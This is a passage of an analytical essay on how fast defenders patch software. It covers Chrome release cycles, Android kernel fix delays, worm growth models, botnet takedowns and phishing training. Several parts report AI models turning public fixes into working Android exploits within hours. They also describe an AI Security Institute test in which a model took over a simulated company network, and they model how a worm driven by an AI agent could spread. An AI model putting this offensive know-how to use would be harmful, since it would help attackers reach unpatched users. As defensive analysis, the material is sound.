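With updates every 14 days, the average wait for a release is 7 days, which leaves about 8 of the 15 days for verifying and copying. Weekly updates cut the wait to 3.5 days and the gap to about 11.5. Two evenly spaced releases a week would cut the wait to 1.75 days and the gap to under 10. Each doubling of the release rate saves half as much as the one before, and the 8 days of verifying and copying become a growing share of the gap. Google's 2026 post gives no new average, so it's unclear how far automation has shortened those 8 days.

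The hint also helps attackers target other browsers that use Chromium's code, such as Microsoft Edge and Opera, and Google doesn't control when those update. Mason and Ravichandran (2026), in *Fresher features, faster fixes*, say that Microsoft, Mozilla and Brave are also adopting shorter release cycles.

### The surge of 2026 and the twice-weekly pilot

In early 2026 Google built a system in which its Gemini model searches Chrome's whole code for flaws. One flaw it found had been there for more than 13 years. An attacker who had already taken over the process that displays a page could have used it to trick the browser into reading files on the user's computer. By March Google had received more bug reports than in all of 2025. A person used to spend from five minutes to more than half an hour triaging each report. Software now does much of that work. AI agents propose several fixes for most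 flaws, a separate agent criticises them, and others write tests, which Google says can save up to weeks of a developer's time. Developers still review the result.

Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 milestones combined, which averaged fewer than 47 each. Counts for later versions come from Google's notes, including Google (2026) for Chrome 152, and from press reports by Clubic (*Chrome : Google corrige cette fois plus de 350 failles de sécurité*) for 151 and 156, ETV Bharat (*Chrome 155 Update Fixes 247 Security Flaws, Including 4 Critical Bugs*, 2026) for 154, and ASCII.jp (*Google Chromeに213件の脆弱性 最新版に更新を*) for 157.

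| Chrome version | Released in 2026 | Security fixes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 149 and 150 | by July | 1,072 together |
| 151 | July or August | 370 |
| 152 | August | 327 |
| 153 | 8 September | 230 |
| 154 | 22 September (planned date) | 108 |
| 155 | 6 October | 247 |
| 156 | about 20 October | 353 |
| 157 | 3 November | 213 |
| 158 | 17 November | 204 |

The later milestones each fixed fewer bugs mainly because milestones became more frequent. Versions 154 to 158 fixed 1,125 bugs in ten weeks, or about 112 a week, not counting the updates between milestones. Versions 149 and 150 fixed about 134 a week, assuming each covered the usual four weeks. The surge therefore continued into the autumn at a rate not much below its peak.

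Fix counts don't measure danger, partly because milestones also clear old backlogs. Chrome 152, for example, fixed a moderate flaw that a researcher had reported in September 2021. By ETV Bharat's count in early October, attackers had exploited at least seven Chrome flaws in 2026 before a fix existed, which is tiny compared with the number of fixes. A faster release schedule doesn't protect anyone from such a flaw until Google learns of it. For other flaws, it mainly gives attackers less time to use what the public code reveals.

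Google changed two schedules in response. It now releases milestones every two weeks instead of every four, beginning with Chrome 153 on 8 September. Mason and Ravichandran give the growing volume of patches from AI tools as one reason. On 30 July, Google also announced a pilot of two security releases a week. A few days later, TechRepublic's *Google Tests Twice-Weekly Chrome Security Updates as AI Finds More Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that Google had not said whether the pilot would become permanent.

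The pilot does not appear to have become standard. Mason and Ravichandran's September announcement doesn't mention it. The change log for the release of 27 October starts from the first build of Chrome 156, so Google shipped no other update in the week or so between that build and the release. In November, Google did release an update on the 9th that fixed nine flaws, some already under attack, according to ASCII.jp's *Google Chromeに深刻度”高”の脆弱性 すでに悪用も*. Sista (2026) announced another on the 11th in *Stable Channel Update for Desktop*, and the next came six days later. Google has long shipped unscheduled updates for flaws under attack, so one week with two releases doesn't show that the schedule has changed.

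The two-week milestone cycle may not be fully regular either. Chrome 159 would have been due on 1 December, but PCQuest's *Chrome patches 229 security flaws* (2026) reports that Google released an update to Chrome 158 that day, fixing 229 flaws, 21 of them critical.

### Waiting for the restart

Each Chrome update rolls out over days or weeks, according to Google's notes. Some versions start as a staged rollout, going to a small share of users first so that Google can catch problems before widening it. Once Chrome has downloaded an update, it keeps running the old code until it restarts. It notifies users, who can choose "Not now".

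The security team says that this wait can contribute significantly to the risk of n-day attacks, compared with the one to two days needed to produce a fix. Its post doesn't say how long users wait. If a user restarts at regular intervals and a fix is ready at a random moment, the average delay is half the release interval plus half the restart interval. The table leaves out verification and the gradual rollout.

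| Average delay in days | User restarts daily | Weekly | Every four weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release every two weeks | 7.5 | 10.5 | 21 |
| Release every week | 4 | 7 | 17.5 |
| Two releases a week | 2.25 | 5.25 | 15.75 |

Going from weekly to twice-weekly releases cuts the delay by almost half for someone who restarts the browser daily, but by only a tenth for someone who keeps it open for a month. Someone who restarts monthly would gain far more from restarting every week.

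*Who Patches the Lightning Network?* (2026), a study of Bitcoin payment software, summarises earlier findings that put more weight on the vendor. Frei and colleagues found that automatic updates are the main factor in how fast client programs are patched across a population, and Sarabi and colleagues found that the vendor's speed matters more than the user's promptness. These findings are compatible with Google's concern, because a user's delay of a week is a small part of the total when the vendor takes 35 days but can be the largest part when the vendor takes a few days.

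*Who Patches the Lightning Network?* also gives figures for software whose operators choose when to upgrade. About 68% of computers running Geth, a program for joining the Ethereum network, were two or more releases behind. About 40% of those running Parity, another Ethereum program, were still vulnerable a month after a security advisory, which implies a median patch time of about 23 days under the exponential assumption. Chrome users who restart weekly probably patch much faster.

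Google is trying two ways to avoid making users restart Chrome themselves. The first is to restart it when nobody will notice. On a Mac, programs usually keep running after the user closes all their windows. Since version 150, Chrome restarts by itself if it has an update waiting and no windows open. This helps only people who close every window, not those who keep dozens of tabs open for weeks and need it most.

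The second is what Google calls dynamic patching. Chrome runs as several processes, including a main browser process and helper processes that display pages and handle graphics. Dynamic patching would replace the helper processes one at a time with updated versions while the browser keeps running. Google expects this to make a full restart unnecessary in most cases, but it is still developing the feature and had given no date as of TechRepublic's report.

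How much replacing the helper processes would help depends on where the flaws are. In Chrome 158, some of the critical fixes were in graphics code, which runs in a helper process. In Chrome 152, seven of the ten critical flaws were in Aura and Views, which draw the browser's own interface, or in Chromecast. At least some of that code probably runs in the main process, so replacing the helpers wouldn't fix it.

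### Companies that choose to wait

Company administrators often decide when staff get an update, because a new browser version can break a program the business depends on. Google's notice to administrators, *Chrome browser moving to a 2 week release cycle*, acknowledges concerns about the burden of more frequent updates and offers a slower channel. According to Google's *Extended Stable channel*, that channel gets a new milestone every eight weeks and is available only on managed Windows and Mac computers.

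Computers on the slow channel still get weekly updates with the same security fixes wherever Google can adapt them to the older version. Complex changes are the exception, and a complex fix that ships in the first milestone after the shared one reaches the slow channel six weeks later. Google calls the two-week channel the most secure choice and says that most enterprise users should be on it.

Companies that turn off automatic updates have no such guarantee. Google's *Chrome Security Update FAQ* says that doing so makes them less secure and creates more work for them. It also advises against installing only the updates that fix flaws already under attack, because flaws become easier to exploit once a fix is released. Google has an interest in everyone running the latest version, since it then doesn't have to maintain old ones, but its reasoning is sound. Google also provides a setting that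 reminds users to restart and, after a period administrators choose, forces a restart. The IT department can then finish the update without relying on users, and one setting can cover thousands of computers.

Google accepts some delay in its own products too. According to Google's *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*, Chromebooks get new versions after dedicated testing. In August, some Chromebooks on long-term support were still running version 144 with selected security fixes, while desktops had moved to 152.

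### Android: when the fix passes through several hands

Android phones use a version of the Linux kernel, and a fix for it goes through several stages. Linux developers add it to their public code and copy it to the long-term versions they maintain. Google merges those versions into its own Android kernel branches. The phone's maker then builds new firmware and sends it out, and the owner installs it and reboots.

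Shehada and Qian (2026) measured these stages in *Aftershock* for Linux flaws that an ordinary Android app could exploit. They counted each flaw separately for each Google kernel branch. Where a branch received a fix, the median delay after the public Linux fix was 21.5 days. With the cases still waiting for a fix included, the median was at least 71.4 days. Fixes reached the firmware of Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones after a median of 181 days, about 12 times the 15-day patch gap Chrome had before it moved to weekly updates.

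The 181 days come from only eight pairs of flaw and phone, all of which received a fix during the study. Including flaws that were still unpatched would probably lengthen the median, as it did for the kernel branches. Pixels should also be a favourable case, because Google both maintains the Android kernel and makes the phones. A fix for another brand has to pass from one company to another. Earlier studies that Shehada and Qian cite found delays of months or years.

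The fix is public during this wait, as with Chromium, and the researchers tested what an attacker could do with it. Their system used commercially available AI models to turn 17 of the flaws into working attacks that gave an ordinary app full control of the phone's system. The median successful attack took 14.3 hours of the model's work, and the median cost was $321. The median wait for Pixel firmware is about 300 times as long as those 14.3 hours.

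A careful Pixel owner can't do much about this. On the day of release, 64.1% of the Pixel firmware images in the study still contained at least one of the flaws, even though it was already listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. An owner who installed one of those images that day and rebooted at once was still exposed. Most of the delay for the Android kernel comes before the owner has anything to install, whereas for Chrome the last step may now be the slowest.

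The number of organisations involved explains only part of the delay. Only three of the 17 exploited flaws appeared in Google's monthly Android security bulletins. The researchers take this as a sign that Android's maintainers often don't know which Linux fixes matter for phones. They suggest that maintainers could use the same automated testing to find out, which would be a small burden compared with six months of exposure.

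Chrome on the same phone avoids this chain because Google distributes updates through its Play store, usually within days, with the same security fixes as the desktop version. On the iPhone, Chrome has to use WebKit, Apple's browser engine, so engine fixes arrive when Apple updates the phone's operating system and the owner installs that update.

### How much interruption people accept

Any automatic update interrupts something, and how often people tolerate that limits how fast the update can take effect. Chrome is an easy case because it usually reopens the user's tabs after a restart, though not private (Incognito) tabs, and Google says it is still working on restoring more complex sessions. A kernel update requires rebooting the whole phone or computer. Microsoft's Autopatch service forces a restart on day 11, which gives people more time than a browser would need.

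Equipment that has to run all the time is even harder to update. A hospital monitor or a factory controller may have no convenient moment for a restart, and its operators often want to test an update first. Lohn counts defenders' need for reliability and their heavier bureaucracy among the attacker's advantages. A defender's faulty update may cause the outage it was meant to prevent, while an attacker can abandon a failed attempt. The risk of a faulty update is also why Google rolls out new versions gradually. If each rollout takes a week or more and Google releases twice a week, some users will still be waiting for one version when the next comes out. That does no harm if each version includes the earlier fixes, but releasing more often can't shorten the delay below the time the rollout takes.

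A vendor can avoid waiting for users by making old versions stop working, as the cryptocurrency Zcash does when its network upgrades. This suits a network whose members all need compatible software, but few people would accept a browser that shut down in the middle of a task.

Fewer flaws would mean fewer urgent restarts. Google is moving parts of Chrome to programming languages that prevent common memory errors, and it uses AI systems to check new code before adding it. In May 2026 those checks stopped more than 20 flaws from reaching users. That is far fewer than the 1,072 fixed in two versions, but most of those fixes were for mistakes in existing code, which checks on new code can't catch.

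## Worms and botnets: filtering networks or fixing each device

Google can fix Chrome on most computers because it can send them updates. Many routers, cameras and TV boxes have no working update channel, and attackers have taken over millions of them with worms. A worm is a program that breaks into a machine and uses it to search for more victims, without a person directing it. A botnet is a group of infected machines controlled by the same operators, who often build it with a worm. Defenders can filter the traffic that carries the infection or the operators' commands, or they can fix the devices one at a time.

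### The arithmetic of a worm

Every machine that a worm infects joins the search for the next victim, so the attack speeds up as it goes. The usual model comes from epidemiology:

di/dt = β × i × (1 − i).

Here i is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and β is the number of new victims each infected machine finds per hour while nearly all the others are still clean. Early in the outbreak, the number of infected machines doubles every ln 2 / β hours.

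In July 2001 a worm called Code-Red used a known flaw in Microsoft's web server software to infect almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated a similar worm in *Internet Quarantine* (2003). In their simulation, 360,000 machines are vulnerable, and each infected machine tries ten random internet addresses a second, out of about 4.3 billion. One address in roughly 11,900 belongs to a vulnerable machine, so an infected machine finds a victim every 20 minutes on average. β is therefore about 3 per hour, and the number of infected machines doubles about every 14 minutes.

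Starting from one machine, the formula gives about 20 infected machines after an hour, 420 after two hours, 8,300 after three, 118,000 after four and 327,000, nearly all the vulnerable machines, after five. There is almost nothing to notice in the first two hours. With the 43-day median patching time from Verizon's data, 0.3% of owners would have patched after four hours. In 2001, it took 16 days for most owners of the real machines to fix the flaw, and thousands had not done so six weeks later.

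The formula describes an average outbreak, but some worms spread faster because of chance early on. In 100 simulated outbreaks, the worm had infected an average of 55% of its potential victims after four hours, but in the worst 5% of outbreaks it had infected at least 80%. Moore and colleagues therefore judged defenses by whether they would work in 95 out of 100 outbreaks.

### Blocking addresses or blocking content

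The study compared two kinds of filter. Address blacklisting drops all traffic from machines on a list of known infected addresses. Content filtering drops any traffic that contains the worm's signature, a pattern found in every copy. The worm counted as contained if it reached no more than 1% of vulnerable machines in 24 hours. The study initially assumed that every machine on the internet took part in the defense.

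Blacklisting contained the worm only if it blocked each infected machine within 20 minutes, the time an infected machine needs to find a victim. With blocking that fast, each infected machine infects fewer than one other on average, so the outbreak dies out. Longer delays let the worm keep growing, and with a two-hour delay it reaches every vulnerable machine within a day. Content filtering could begin up to about two hours after the first infection and still contain the worm, because a single signature blocks all later copies.

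Content filtering loses that advantage if the worm's copies differ. Moore and colleagues note that a worm that keeps changing its own code could, in the extreme case, need a separate signature for every infected machine, which would make content filtering no better than blacklisting. Language models can rewrite code easily, so blacklisting's 20-minute limit could apply to a worm that uses one. Cloudflare's experience with React2Shell suggests that content filtering would often keep some of its advantage, because many variants of one attack still share a signature.

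Faster worms leave less time for both defenses. At 100 probes a second, ten times Code-Red's rate, blacklisting must take effect within 3 minutes to keep infections to 10%, and content filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 probes a second, content filtering must take effect within about two minutes, which is too little time for a person to approve the filter.

### Twenty providers or thousands of customer networks

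Nobody can make every machine take part, so the researchers also tested partial defenses on a map of the 11,582 networks that made up the internet in July 2001. In one test, customer networks such as companies and universities filtered traffic at their own borders. In the other, the largest internet providers filtered all traffic crossing their networks, including traffic between other networks.

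With a two-hour reaction time, the worm infected over 25% of vulnerable machines when three-quarters of customer networks filtered traffic. Filtering by the 20 largest providers held it to a minority of machines, and filtering by the 40 largest held it to under 5%. Half of the customer networks, more than 5,000 organisations, contained the worm less effectively than 100 providers did.

The reason is that the ten largest providers alone were on 88% of the paths between vulnerable machines. The next table combines the study's coverage figures with the growth formula, assuming that the unblocked paths are spread evenly and that most machines are still uninfected.

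| Providers that filter | Paths blocked | Doubling time at Code-Red's speed | Doubling time at ten times that speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 14 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 10 largest | 88.3% | 2 hours | 12 minutes |
| 20 largest | 95.0% | 4.6 hours | 28 minutes |
| 40 largest | 98.2% | 13 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 100 largest | 98.9% | 21 hours | 2.1 hours |

A filter with gaps slows a worm down without stopping it. That may be enough against Code-Red, whose 13-hour doubling time gives people most of a day to prepare a better response. But in the simulation, the 100 largest providers could not stop the faster worm, which sends 100 probes a second, from infecting at least 18% of machines, even if they reacted in less than a second. When all 11,582 networks filtered, 0.7% of paths between vulnerable machines still stayed open, presumably because they ran inside a single network.

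The simulation used a map of the internet that is more than 25 years old, and it assumed that providers could read the traffic they carried. Most web traffic is now encrypted, so a provider can still block an address but usually can't look for a signature. Companies that decrypt traffic on a site's behalf, as Cloudflare does for its customers, still can. The general finding, that a few well-placed networks do more than thousands of scattered ones, doesn't depend on those details.

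### Patch servers that can't keep up

*Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* (Shakkottai and Srikant, 2006) shows that a vendor cannot keep up with a worm by sending patches from a fixed number of servers. The servers deliver patches at a constant rate, while the number of infected machines grows exponentially.

One model simulated a Code-Red-like worm with a measured infection rate (β) of 1.8 per hour, which gives a doubling time of 23 minutes. The servers could deliver about 7,800 patches every 33 minutes. Infections still peaked at roughly 230,000 machines after about seven and a half hours, and clearing them all took 25 hours. Faster servers would barely have helped, because the peak depends only logarithmically on the delivery rate.

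Their alternative was to let every patched machine pass the patch on to others, after checking that nobody had tampered with it. The patch then spreads exponentially too. The outcome depends on γ, the ratio of the patch's maximum rate of spread to the worm's. If the two spread equally fast (γ = 1), infections in the simulation peaked at 110,000 and ended after about 14 hours. If the patch spread twice as fast, they peaked at 1,800 and ended after five hours. Defenders can also raise γ by slowing the worm, for instance by limiting how many new machines each computer can contact per second. Moore and colleagues cite work suggesting that such limits could slow a worm up to tenfold if every machine had them.

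Nobody had built such a patch-sharing system by 2006, and the model leaves out the slowest part because it assumes that a patch exists while the outbreak is still small and that each machine installs it as soon as a server or neighbour is free. In 2001 the patch was available, but most owners took 16 days to install it. Even patches delivered instantly would have to wait for a restart, as Chrome updates do. Some worms spread too fast for any of this. In 2003, Slammer infected more than 90% of its potential victims within 10 minutes.

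### Aisuru, and why owners leave infected devices alone

Aisuru is a botnet of home equipment whose operators rent it out for denial-of-service attacks, which knock a target offline by flooding it with traffic. According to Krebs on Security (2026), it appeared in late 2024 and was launching record-size attacks by mid-2025. In October 2025 the operators used it to start a second botnet, Kimwolf, which could infect devices that a home network normally shields from the internet. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), these two botnets and two rivals, JackSkid and Mossad, had together infected more than three million devices by March 2026. Most were video recorders, webcams and routers. Akamai, a content delivery network company that helped with the investigation, estimates 1 to 4 million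 for Aisuru and Kimwolf alone, a range so wide that changes in the number of devices are hard to measure.

The owners of these devices have little reason to act, because an infected camera or router still works and the harm falls on whoever it floods with traffic. Shakkottai and Srikant note that the worms they studied tended to leave their hosts working, because a dead host can't spread the worm. To secure a device, its owner would have to log in to a settings page they may never have opened, and many have never changed its password. Criminals got into the routers in the Moobot botnet through publicly known default passwords, according to the U.S. Justice Department.

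Sometimes the owner can't fix the device. In November 2026 Google shut down the servers behind XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. The malware let strangers route their traffic through the owner's home connection. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) reports that it was preinstalled, and that Google and other experts hold the boxes' Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, responsible. *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that the malware switches off Google's malware scanner and reinstalls itself from a protected part of the storage after every reboot, so deleting the app doesn't get rid of it.

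### Cutting the botnet off from its operators

A botnet also has a control point, because its infected devices usually get their orders from a few command servers. Removing or blocking those servers cuts off all the devices at once, without having to touch any of them. Defenders tried this several times against the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets.

| Date | Action | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
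| August 2025 | Authorities seized an earlier botnet, Rapper Bot, and arrested its alleged leader | Aisuru and Kimwolf grew to full strength |
| From October 2025 | The internet provider Lumen blocked more than 550 command servers over four months | Kimwolf's operators first restored service within hours |
| December 2025 | Takedowns of Kimwolf's command servers | The developers added a function to the malware to get round such takedowns |
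| 2 January 2026 | The security firm Synthient published the weakness Kimwolf used to spread | Kimwolf's spread slowed somewhat, and other botnets copied the method |
| 19 March 2026 | US authorities seized domains and servers of all four botnets, alongside police action in Germany and Canada | Recorded Aisuru attacks stopped, then resumed in April at a third of the old rate |

Lumen used a filter of the kind that Moore and colleagues simulated, but it targeted the operators' servers instead of the infected machines. Lumen's network discarded all traffic to and from those servers. When the operators rented new ones, Lumen blocked each replacement as it appeared, according to Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*. Kimwolf still reached about 800,000 devices by mid-October. The Rapper Bot seizure may have helped it, since Chris Formosa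 of Lumen told CyberScoop that removing Rapper Bot had paved the way for Aisuru and Kimwolf. Unit 42 found the version of Kimwolf with the new function on 3 February 2026, within about two months of the takedowns that prompted the change.

The March seizure has the best before-and-after data because the security firm Bitsight was recording the commands that Aisuru's servers sent to infected devices. Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* gives an average of 1,559 attack commands a day over the three weeks before the seizure. On 19 March the count fell from 686 to zero overnight. Bitsight recorded no more until 15 April, then an average of 521 a day, with repeated outages of several days. By July the botnet had not returned to its earlier level.

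If Aisuru was really silent for those 27 days, and would otherwise have kept up its earlier average, the seizure prevented about 42,000 attack commands before April and about 1,000 a day afterwards. But some of the silence may be an artefact, because Bitsight lost its connection to the botnet along with the servers and regained it through a new sample of the malware. Bitsight also counted 123 new server addresses in the week of 24 March, so the operators were rebuilding. The number of commands doesn't measure damage, since 98% of them ordered 60-second attacks and the size of each flood depended on how many devices took part.

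The later drop to a third is better evidence because Bitsight had a working connection again by then and the number of servers in use also fell, to about one address a week for several months. The operators ran most attacks from one server at a time and kept each for about a month, so they had not started rotating servers faster to hide. An arrest may have contributed to the drop. Krebs on Security reports that in May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf.

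None of these actions removed the malware or fixed the flaw on any device. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) reports that on 18 March, the day before the seizure, researchers at Nokia described a new botnet that had already infected tens of thousands of Android TV boxes and was deleting other botnets' malware from them. Such a botnet can take over devices whose operators lost control of them in a seizure.

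The operators have also begun to avoid one of the control points that authorities used. Aisuru's devices used to find their command servers by looking up an ordinary domain name, and after the March operation the registrar for the Russian .su domain suspended the name in use. By the end of June the operators were installing new software on victims' devices that reads the server addresses from a record on the Ethereum blockchain. No registrar can suspend that record, but it still has to contain real internet addresses (Bitsight found five), and a provider such as Lumen can block those.

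### Cleaning devices by court order

Police can also access infected devices remotely. In the United States, a court can authorise the FBI to send commands to machines it doesn't own. The U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* describes a recent case in which a Russian military intelligence unit had taken over home and office routers. The unit had changed how the routers looked up internet addresses, which let it collect users' passwords and login tokens. According to iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies*, the FBI sent its commands to thousands of routers without telling the owners first.

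Remote cleanup changes the device itself, which a seizure can't do, and it lets one agency defend thousands of people's devices at once. But the changes are limited. In the Moobot operation, the FBI used the criminals' own malware to copy and delete their files, then changed the routers' firewall settings to block remote management until the owners regained control. In an operation against another router network, KV Botnet, restarting a router undid the FBI's changes and left it open to reinfection, according to SecurityWeek. The FBI had to contact the owners afterwards and rely on them to finish securing the routers.

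Reversible changes are probably the right choice when a government alters private property without asking. The FBI tested the KV Botnet commands on the relevant router models to avoid breaking them. That takes time for each model, and botnets of recorders, cameras and TV boxes include many models. The court-authorized operation against the Russian unit also covered only the US part of the network, while most of the devices in Aisuru and its rivals were in other countries. Cleaning thousands of routers is also a much smaller job than cleaning three million devices. Remote cleaning of this kind would last only until the next reboot on boxes like those in XCPE, which reinstall their malware each time they restart.

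### Companies that nobody updates

Some companies are in much the same position as the owner of an old camera. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them trailing-edge organisations, which depend on old software, have few or no security staff, and are slow to install updates. They cite a UK government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor login, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year. The share that actually updates within two weeks could be lower, because some businesses may not follow their policy, or higher, because some software updates itself.

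Murphy and Stone think this neglect used to be fairly rational. Breaking into a company took skilled people at many steps, there were fewer such people than badly defended companies, and some of those people feared arrest. An obscure firm could expect to be left alone. If its customers' data did leak, the harm fell mostly on the customers. Murphy and Stone argue that AI removes this protection by making each additional attack cheaper and by producing exploits sooner after a flaw becomes known.

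An attacker pays to write an exploit once and can reuse it on every unpatched machine. In Anthropic's tests, a complete attack on Windows cost about $2,000 in model use on average. Working through a particular company's network costs money for each victim, and it is less clear how much AI saves there. So the first effect on small firms may be more worm-like attacks, in which the attacker never learns the victim's name.

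Heavy investment in security eventually favours defenders like Google that search their own code, because a system has a finite number of flaws and they can find them all. A firm that invests nothing gets no benefit from this, and many firms raise spending only after a break-in. The defenses that reach these firms quickly are the ones someone else turns on, such as a hosting company's firewall or an update the vendor installs automatically.

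### Deadlines for owners or duties for makers

Governments can press device owners to fix flaws or press manufacturers to make products that need less fixing. India's computer emergency team has focused on owners. Besides the 12-hour deadline for actively exploited flaws on internet-facing systems, it expects organisations to fix exposed critical flaws within a day and serious flaws within five days, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires companies that make products containing software to develop them securely, disclose flaws and tell users about them.

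Deadlines make some sense for large organisations. Michael Price of VulnCheck says that an organisation has to identify the few flaws attackers will exploit within a day and respond to them in under 24 hours. The 12-hour rule is similarly narrow and applies only to flaws already under attack. It works badly for a trailing-edge firm with nobody to receive the notice at night, and it doesn't help protect household cameras.

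The European approach suits cameras and small firms better, because one manufacturer can protect all the customers who would never have secured their own devices. Varian's analysis of security as a shared good supports this, at least where security depends on everyone's combined efforts and the manufacturer can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. But the approach is slow, partly because safer design reaches people only when they replace their equipment. If half of all cameras are replaced every five years (an invented figure), a rule for new models covers 13% of cameras after one year and 34% after three. Requiring manufacturers to supply updates works faster, but only on devices that can install them without the owner. Andrey Lukashenkov of Vulners supports the idea but warns that complying with the law won't by itself shorten the time attackers have.

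Neither approach deals with a maker like Videostrong, which Google concluded had installed the malware itself. Google had more direct power over Videostrong than most regulators do, because it decides who may sell certified Android devices. Google banned Videostrong and any future subsidiaries from making those devices, cut off Videostrong's software business with certified vendors, and tightened checks on the built-in software of certified TV devices. These steps help future buyers, but people who already own one of the 1.3 million boxes are protected mainly because Google took away the command servers. Google estimates that this also cut criminals off from at least 10 million other infected devices, most of which presumably still carry their malware.

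Price says US policy relies more on buyers and operators defending themselves, partly from fear that regulation would slow growth. He would like more regulation in the US. The costs of regulation are real, but the market doesn't fix insecure cameras, because the person who buys one isn't among the people attacked with it.

### Is "machine speed" new?

Security companies now often warn that AI lets attackers move at "machine speed" and that only AI can keep up. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, rejects both claims in *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, September 2026). He argues that attacks without human involvement are old and far faster than any language model. The Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours in 1988. Slammer's infections doubled every 8.5 seconds. WannaCry reached somewhere between 3 and 16 million computers but encrypted only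 a couple of hundred thousand, because Hutchins triggered a kill switch in its code.

Hutchins then looks at how attackers move from the first compromised computer to the rest of a company's network, the part of an attack that people still do by hand. CrowdStrike, a security vendor, found that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to make their first such move in 2025, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. Hutchins points out that the average had been falling steadily since 2021, before criminals had ChatGPT, so the fall isn't good evidence that AI is responsible. It also isn't evidence that AI played no part in later years, since nobody knows how the trend would have continued without it.

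Hutchins's strongest evidence is a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos Preview a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses and no defenders. The model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. Hutchins estimates the cost at $2,500 to $12,500 per attempt, or about $8,000 to $42,000 per success, and says a criminal could hire several people for that much.

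If a worm driven by an AI agent launches one attempt an hour on a new network from each network it has compromised, and three in ten succeed, then β in the growth formula is 0.3. The number of victims doubles every 2.3 hours, and the worm reaches 360,000 networks in about 43 hours. That is much slower than Code-Red but still much faster than owners patch. At Hutchins's prices, reaching that many networks would cost between $3 billion and $15 billion. An open-weight model running on the victims' own computers would avoid that cost, but few cameras or routers could run one. Break-ins simpler than a full network takeover would also cost less.

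At those prices, AI would be more useful for writing a worm than for running one. A model could find a flaw and write the exploit once, and the worm could be ordinary fast code. In Anthropic's tests, a model turned some fixes into exploits within hours, so such a worm could strike before almost anyone had patched. Hutchins's history of worms shows how fast they can spread once somebody has the exploit.

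The test is also less reassuring than Hutchins suggests. The model completed 22 of 32 steps on average, and its success rate was still rising at the largest budget the institute tried, so later models or bigger budgets should do better. A 30% takeover rate is a poor result against a defended company. But a network with known weaknesses and nobody watching is close to what Murphy and Stone describe, so for trailing-edge firms the 30% success rate may be more relevant than the 70% failure rate. Hutchins also says that attacks automated with AI are still extremely rare. He has seen more of criminals' systems than most people, but he gives no count, and an attack that used AI well might look like any other.

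His advice on defense applies whatever the answer to that question. Many companies take days to get from the first alert to a contained intrusion because several departments have to agree, so a faster AI analyst at the start saves little time. He recommends that security software automatically cut a computer off from the network and lock the user's account when it detects an obvious theft of passwords. A false alarm interrupts one employee for a few minutes. He also recommends removing what the intruder is looking for. Windows has a feature called Credential Guard that keeps stored password data out of reach even of someone who controls the operating system, and another, LAPS, that gives each computer a different administrator password. Both work without having to react to an attack, so the attacker's speed doesn't matter.

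These are endpoint defenses that each company has to turn on. The companies most exposed to cheap attacks are those that haven't yet set up two-factor login. Microsoft makes Credential Guard and LAPS, so how many of those companies ever use them depends largely on its default settings.

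## Phishing and cloned voices: mail providers, phone networks and banks

Credential Guard protects stored passwords from intruders, but it can't stop an employee from typing one into a fake login page. Phishing (sending deceptive messages to get passwords or money) and phone fraud both work by persuading a person, so that person is the endpoint and their judgement is the endpoint defense. Mail providers, phone companies and banks handle the message, the call and the payment, so each has a possible control point.

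### Cheaper messages and imitated voices

Fraudsters used to choose between reaching many people and convincing a few. Bulk email costs almost nothing to send but sounds generic, while a message about one person's job and colleagues takes research. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) predicted that AI would relax this trade-off. They pointed to a system from the security firm ZeroFox that wrote Twitter posts tailored to each target's interests and got a high rate of clicks on its links. Voice cloning does something similar for phone calls by imitating a particular person's voice from a recording, so a caller can pose as a relative or a boss.

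The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report for 2025. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026). That is about 4% of the $20.877 billion lost across all complaints. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists voice clones, fake social profiles and fake identity documents among the uses of AI the FBI described.

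The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. This is weak evidence that AI makes a given scam more lucrative, because $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses came from investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and victims of those scams lose a lot of money with or without AI. The FBI also says that the AI count could be too low. Victims can report the use of AI only if they notice it, and a good voice clone is hard to detect.

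### How much training helps

Many companies train staff by sending them fake phishing emails and showing a page of advice to anyone who clicks, a method known as embedded training. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) tested this method over 15 months on more than 14,000 employees of one company. It found that embedded training, as companies commonly run it, is not effective and can have negative side effects.

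*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a better result from a 12-month programme of fake emails with immediate feedback. The share of staff who fell for a test dropped from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August, then averaged 4.2% in the last quarter. The study credits the training with a 52% reduction within six to eight months, but the time of year probably explains part of it. In summer, many employees were on holiday and ignored the emails or opened them only after coming back. When new employees were joining, they made up less than 10% of the workforce but about 25% of the people who fell for a test, so changes in staffing could also affect the rate.

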